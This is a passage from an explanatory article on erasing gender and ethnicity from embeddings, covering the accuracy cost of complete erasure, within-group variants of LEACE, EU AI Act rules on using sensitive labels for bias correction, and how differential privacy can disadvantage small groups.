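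The proof describes an ideal result, and Simai and colleagues don't claim that training reaches it. The proof also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of gender, which is false for biographies because the proportion of women varies by job. In the researchers' simulations, small departures from independence did little damage.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to block every non-linear attacker without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain gender in something like encrypted form, which no practical test would detect. The 2026 results are a reason to be less pessimistic about ordinary embeddings, but the researchers tested only attackers that they chose. A hospital that uses these methods therefore has no proof that the methods would stop a different attacker.

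### What complete erasure costs

Completely removing an attribute that is correlated with the task limits a classifier's accuracy, whatever the removal method. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, all of them nurses or surgeons, and 90% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. If the vectors reveal nothing about gender, any classifier that uses only the vectors must label the same share, p, of women and men as nurses. It then mislabels at least 0.9 − p of the women and p − 0.2 of the men. Its overall error rate is at least (0.9 − p + p − 0.2)/2 = 0.35 for any p, so its accuracy can't exceed 65%. If 55% of the women and 45% of the men were nurses, the limit would be 95%.

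*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure in the general case as zero mutual information between the vector and the attribute, meaning that knowing the vector doesn't change the odds of any value of the attribute. It also derives an upper bound on how much of the original information can remain.

Ravfogel and colleagues measured the cost as the correlation grew. They varied how many of the positive tweets were in African-American English, with the opposite share among the negative ones, and applied nullspace projection to a sentiment classifier:

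| Share of positive tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | After | Gap in recall before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some of this loss is avoidable. When Akbari and colleagues gave Obliviator the occupation labels and embeddings from a DeepSeek model, it erased gender from the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy. The loss was larger with BERT's embeddings. They infer that the loss reflects how a particular model mixes information about gender and occupation, and not necessarily a real link between the two. This fits with the arithmetic above, which only limits a classifier's maximum accuracy. A classifier that already gets a fifth of the occupations wrong may be below that limit, and may lose little accuracy when gender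 is erased.

The owner also may not want complete erasure. Anyone who knows that a person in the example is a nurse or a surgeon can guess their gender correctly 85% of the time, and no change to the vectors can prevent this while they still reveal the job. The owner could aim instead for vectors that reveal no more about gender than the job does. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear method can't achieve both this and complete erasure without destroying the linear signal for the job. In the example, suppose the average "nurse" score is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and is the same for women and men within each job. The average is then 0.9 over all women and 0.2 over all men. Making these two averages equal while keeping women and men equal within each job requires giving nurses and surgeons the same average score.

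LEACE equalises the average embeddings of women and men over the whole dataset, so it can leave them distinguishable within a job. A study by He and colleagues found this problem in images, where the same algebra applies. They trained a model to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, an attacker who used only the image embeddings did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone, so an ordinary audit would have passed the embeddings. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

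The researchers' variant equalises the means separately for patients with and without the diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost, and its leakage within each group stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Equalising within groups is probably the more useful goal for a hospital that ranks applicants for different jobs, provided the hospital accepts that the job itself may hint at gender.

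### Sensitive labels

All of these erasers must be fitted to data from people whose gender or ethnicity is known. To remove ethnicity from its applicants' embeddings, a hospital must first record the ethnicity of at least some of them. With LEACE, it can record ethnicity for a sample and then apply the fitted formula to everyone else, because the formula's only input is the embedding.

The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, but the EU's AI Act contains an exception for correcting bias. The exception was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced it with Article 4a, which keeps the exception for those providers. Article 4a also extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of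 other AI systems and models, where a bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. It doesn't oblige this wider group to look for bias.

The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art privacy measures such as pseudonymisation.
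- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Deleting the labels works well with an eraser like LEACE, because the hospital can keep the formula without them. But it makes later checks harder, because the hospital would need labels again to test next year whether the eraser still works on new applicants. The ban on access by other parties also seems to rule out sending the labels to a specialist firm.

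Gender is not a special category of personal data. The notes to an online copy of *Article 4a* list the special categories as data on health, genes, ethnicity or race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used for identification. A hospital that collects gender labels to debias its shortlists therefore needs only an ordinary legal ground, but if it collects ethnicity labels, it also needs an exception such as the one in Article 4a.

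### Privacy noise and small groups

Differential privacy can widen the gaps between groups, because the same amount of noise distorts a small group's data proportionally more. If a hospital publishes patient counts with a typical error of 2, the error is 0.1% for a group of 2,000 patients but 20% for a group of 10.

The same thing can happen when a model trains with differential privacy. At each step, the training program limits how far any one note can push the model and adds noise to the total. Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise is typically about 20. If 2,000 notes in standard English each push the model by the full 1 in the same direction, the noise is 1% of their combined push. Ten notes about patients who speak a minority dialect can contribute at most 10, half the size of the noise, so the model may hardly learn the dialect. The limit can also put small groups at a disadvantage because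 their notes are often among those the model predicts badly. Such notes produce the largest pushes, so the limit reduces their influence the most.

Synthetic notes can leave out small groups in the same way. In the voting method described earlier, an invented note about a broken ankle that gets 40 votes is kept despite the noise, but one that gets three votes, about an illness found mainly in one small community, may disappear. A researcher using the synthetic collection would then underestimate that community's needs.

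This effect does not always occur. Differential privacy made little or no difference to bias in the GPT-2 experiment described at the start, and the system that adds noise on the user's device was reported to discriminate less between groups in most tests. Noise can weaken a stereotype as well as a minority's useful signal, and which effect is larger depends on the data, the size of the group and ε. A hospital can find out by training the model with and without noise and comparing its errors for each group, but to do so it again needs to know which group each person belongs to.
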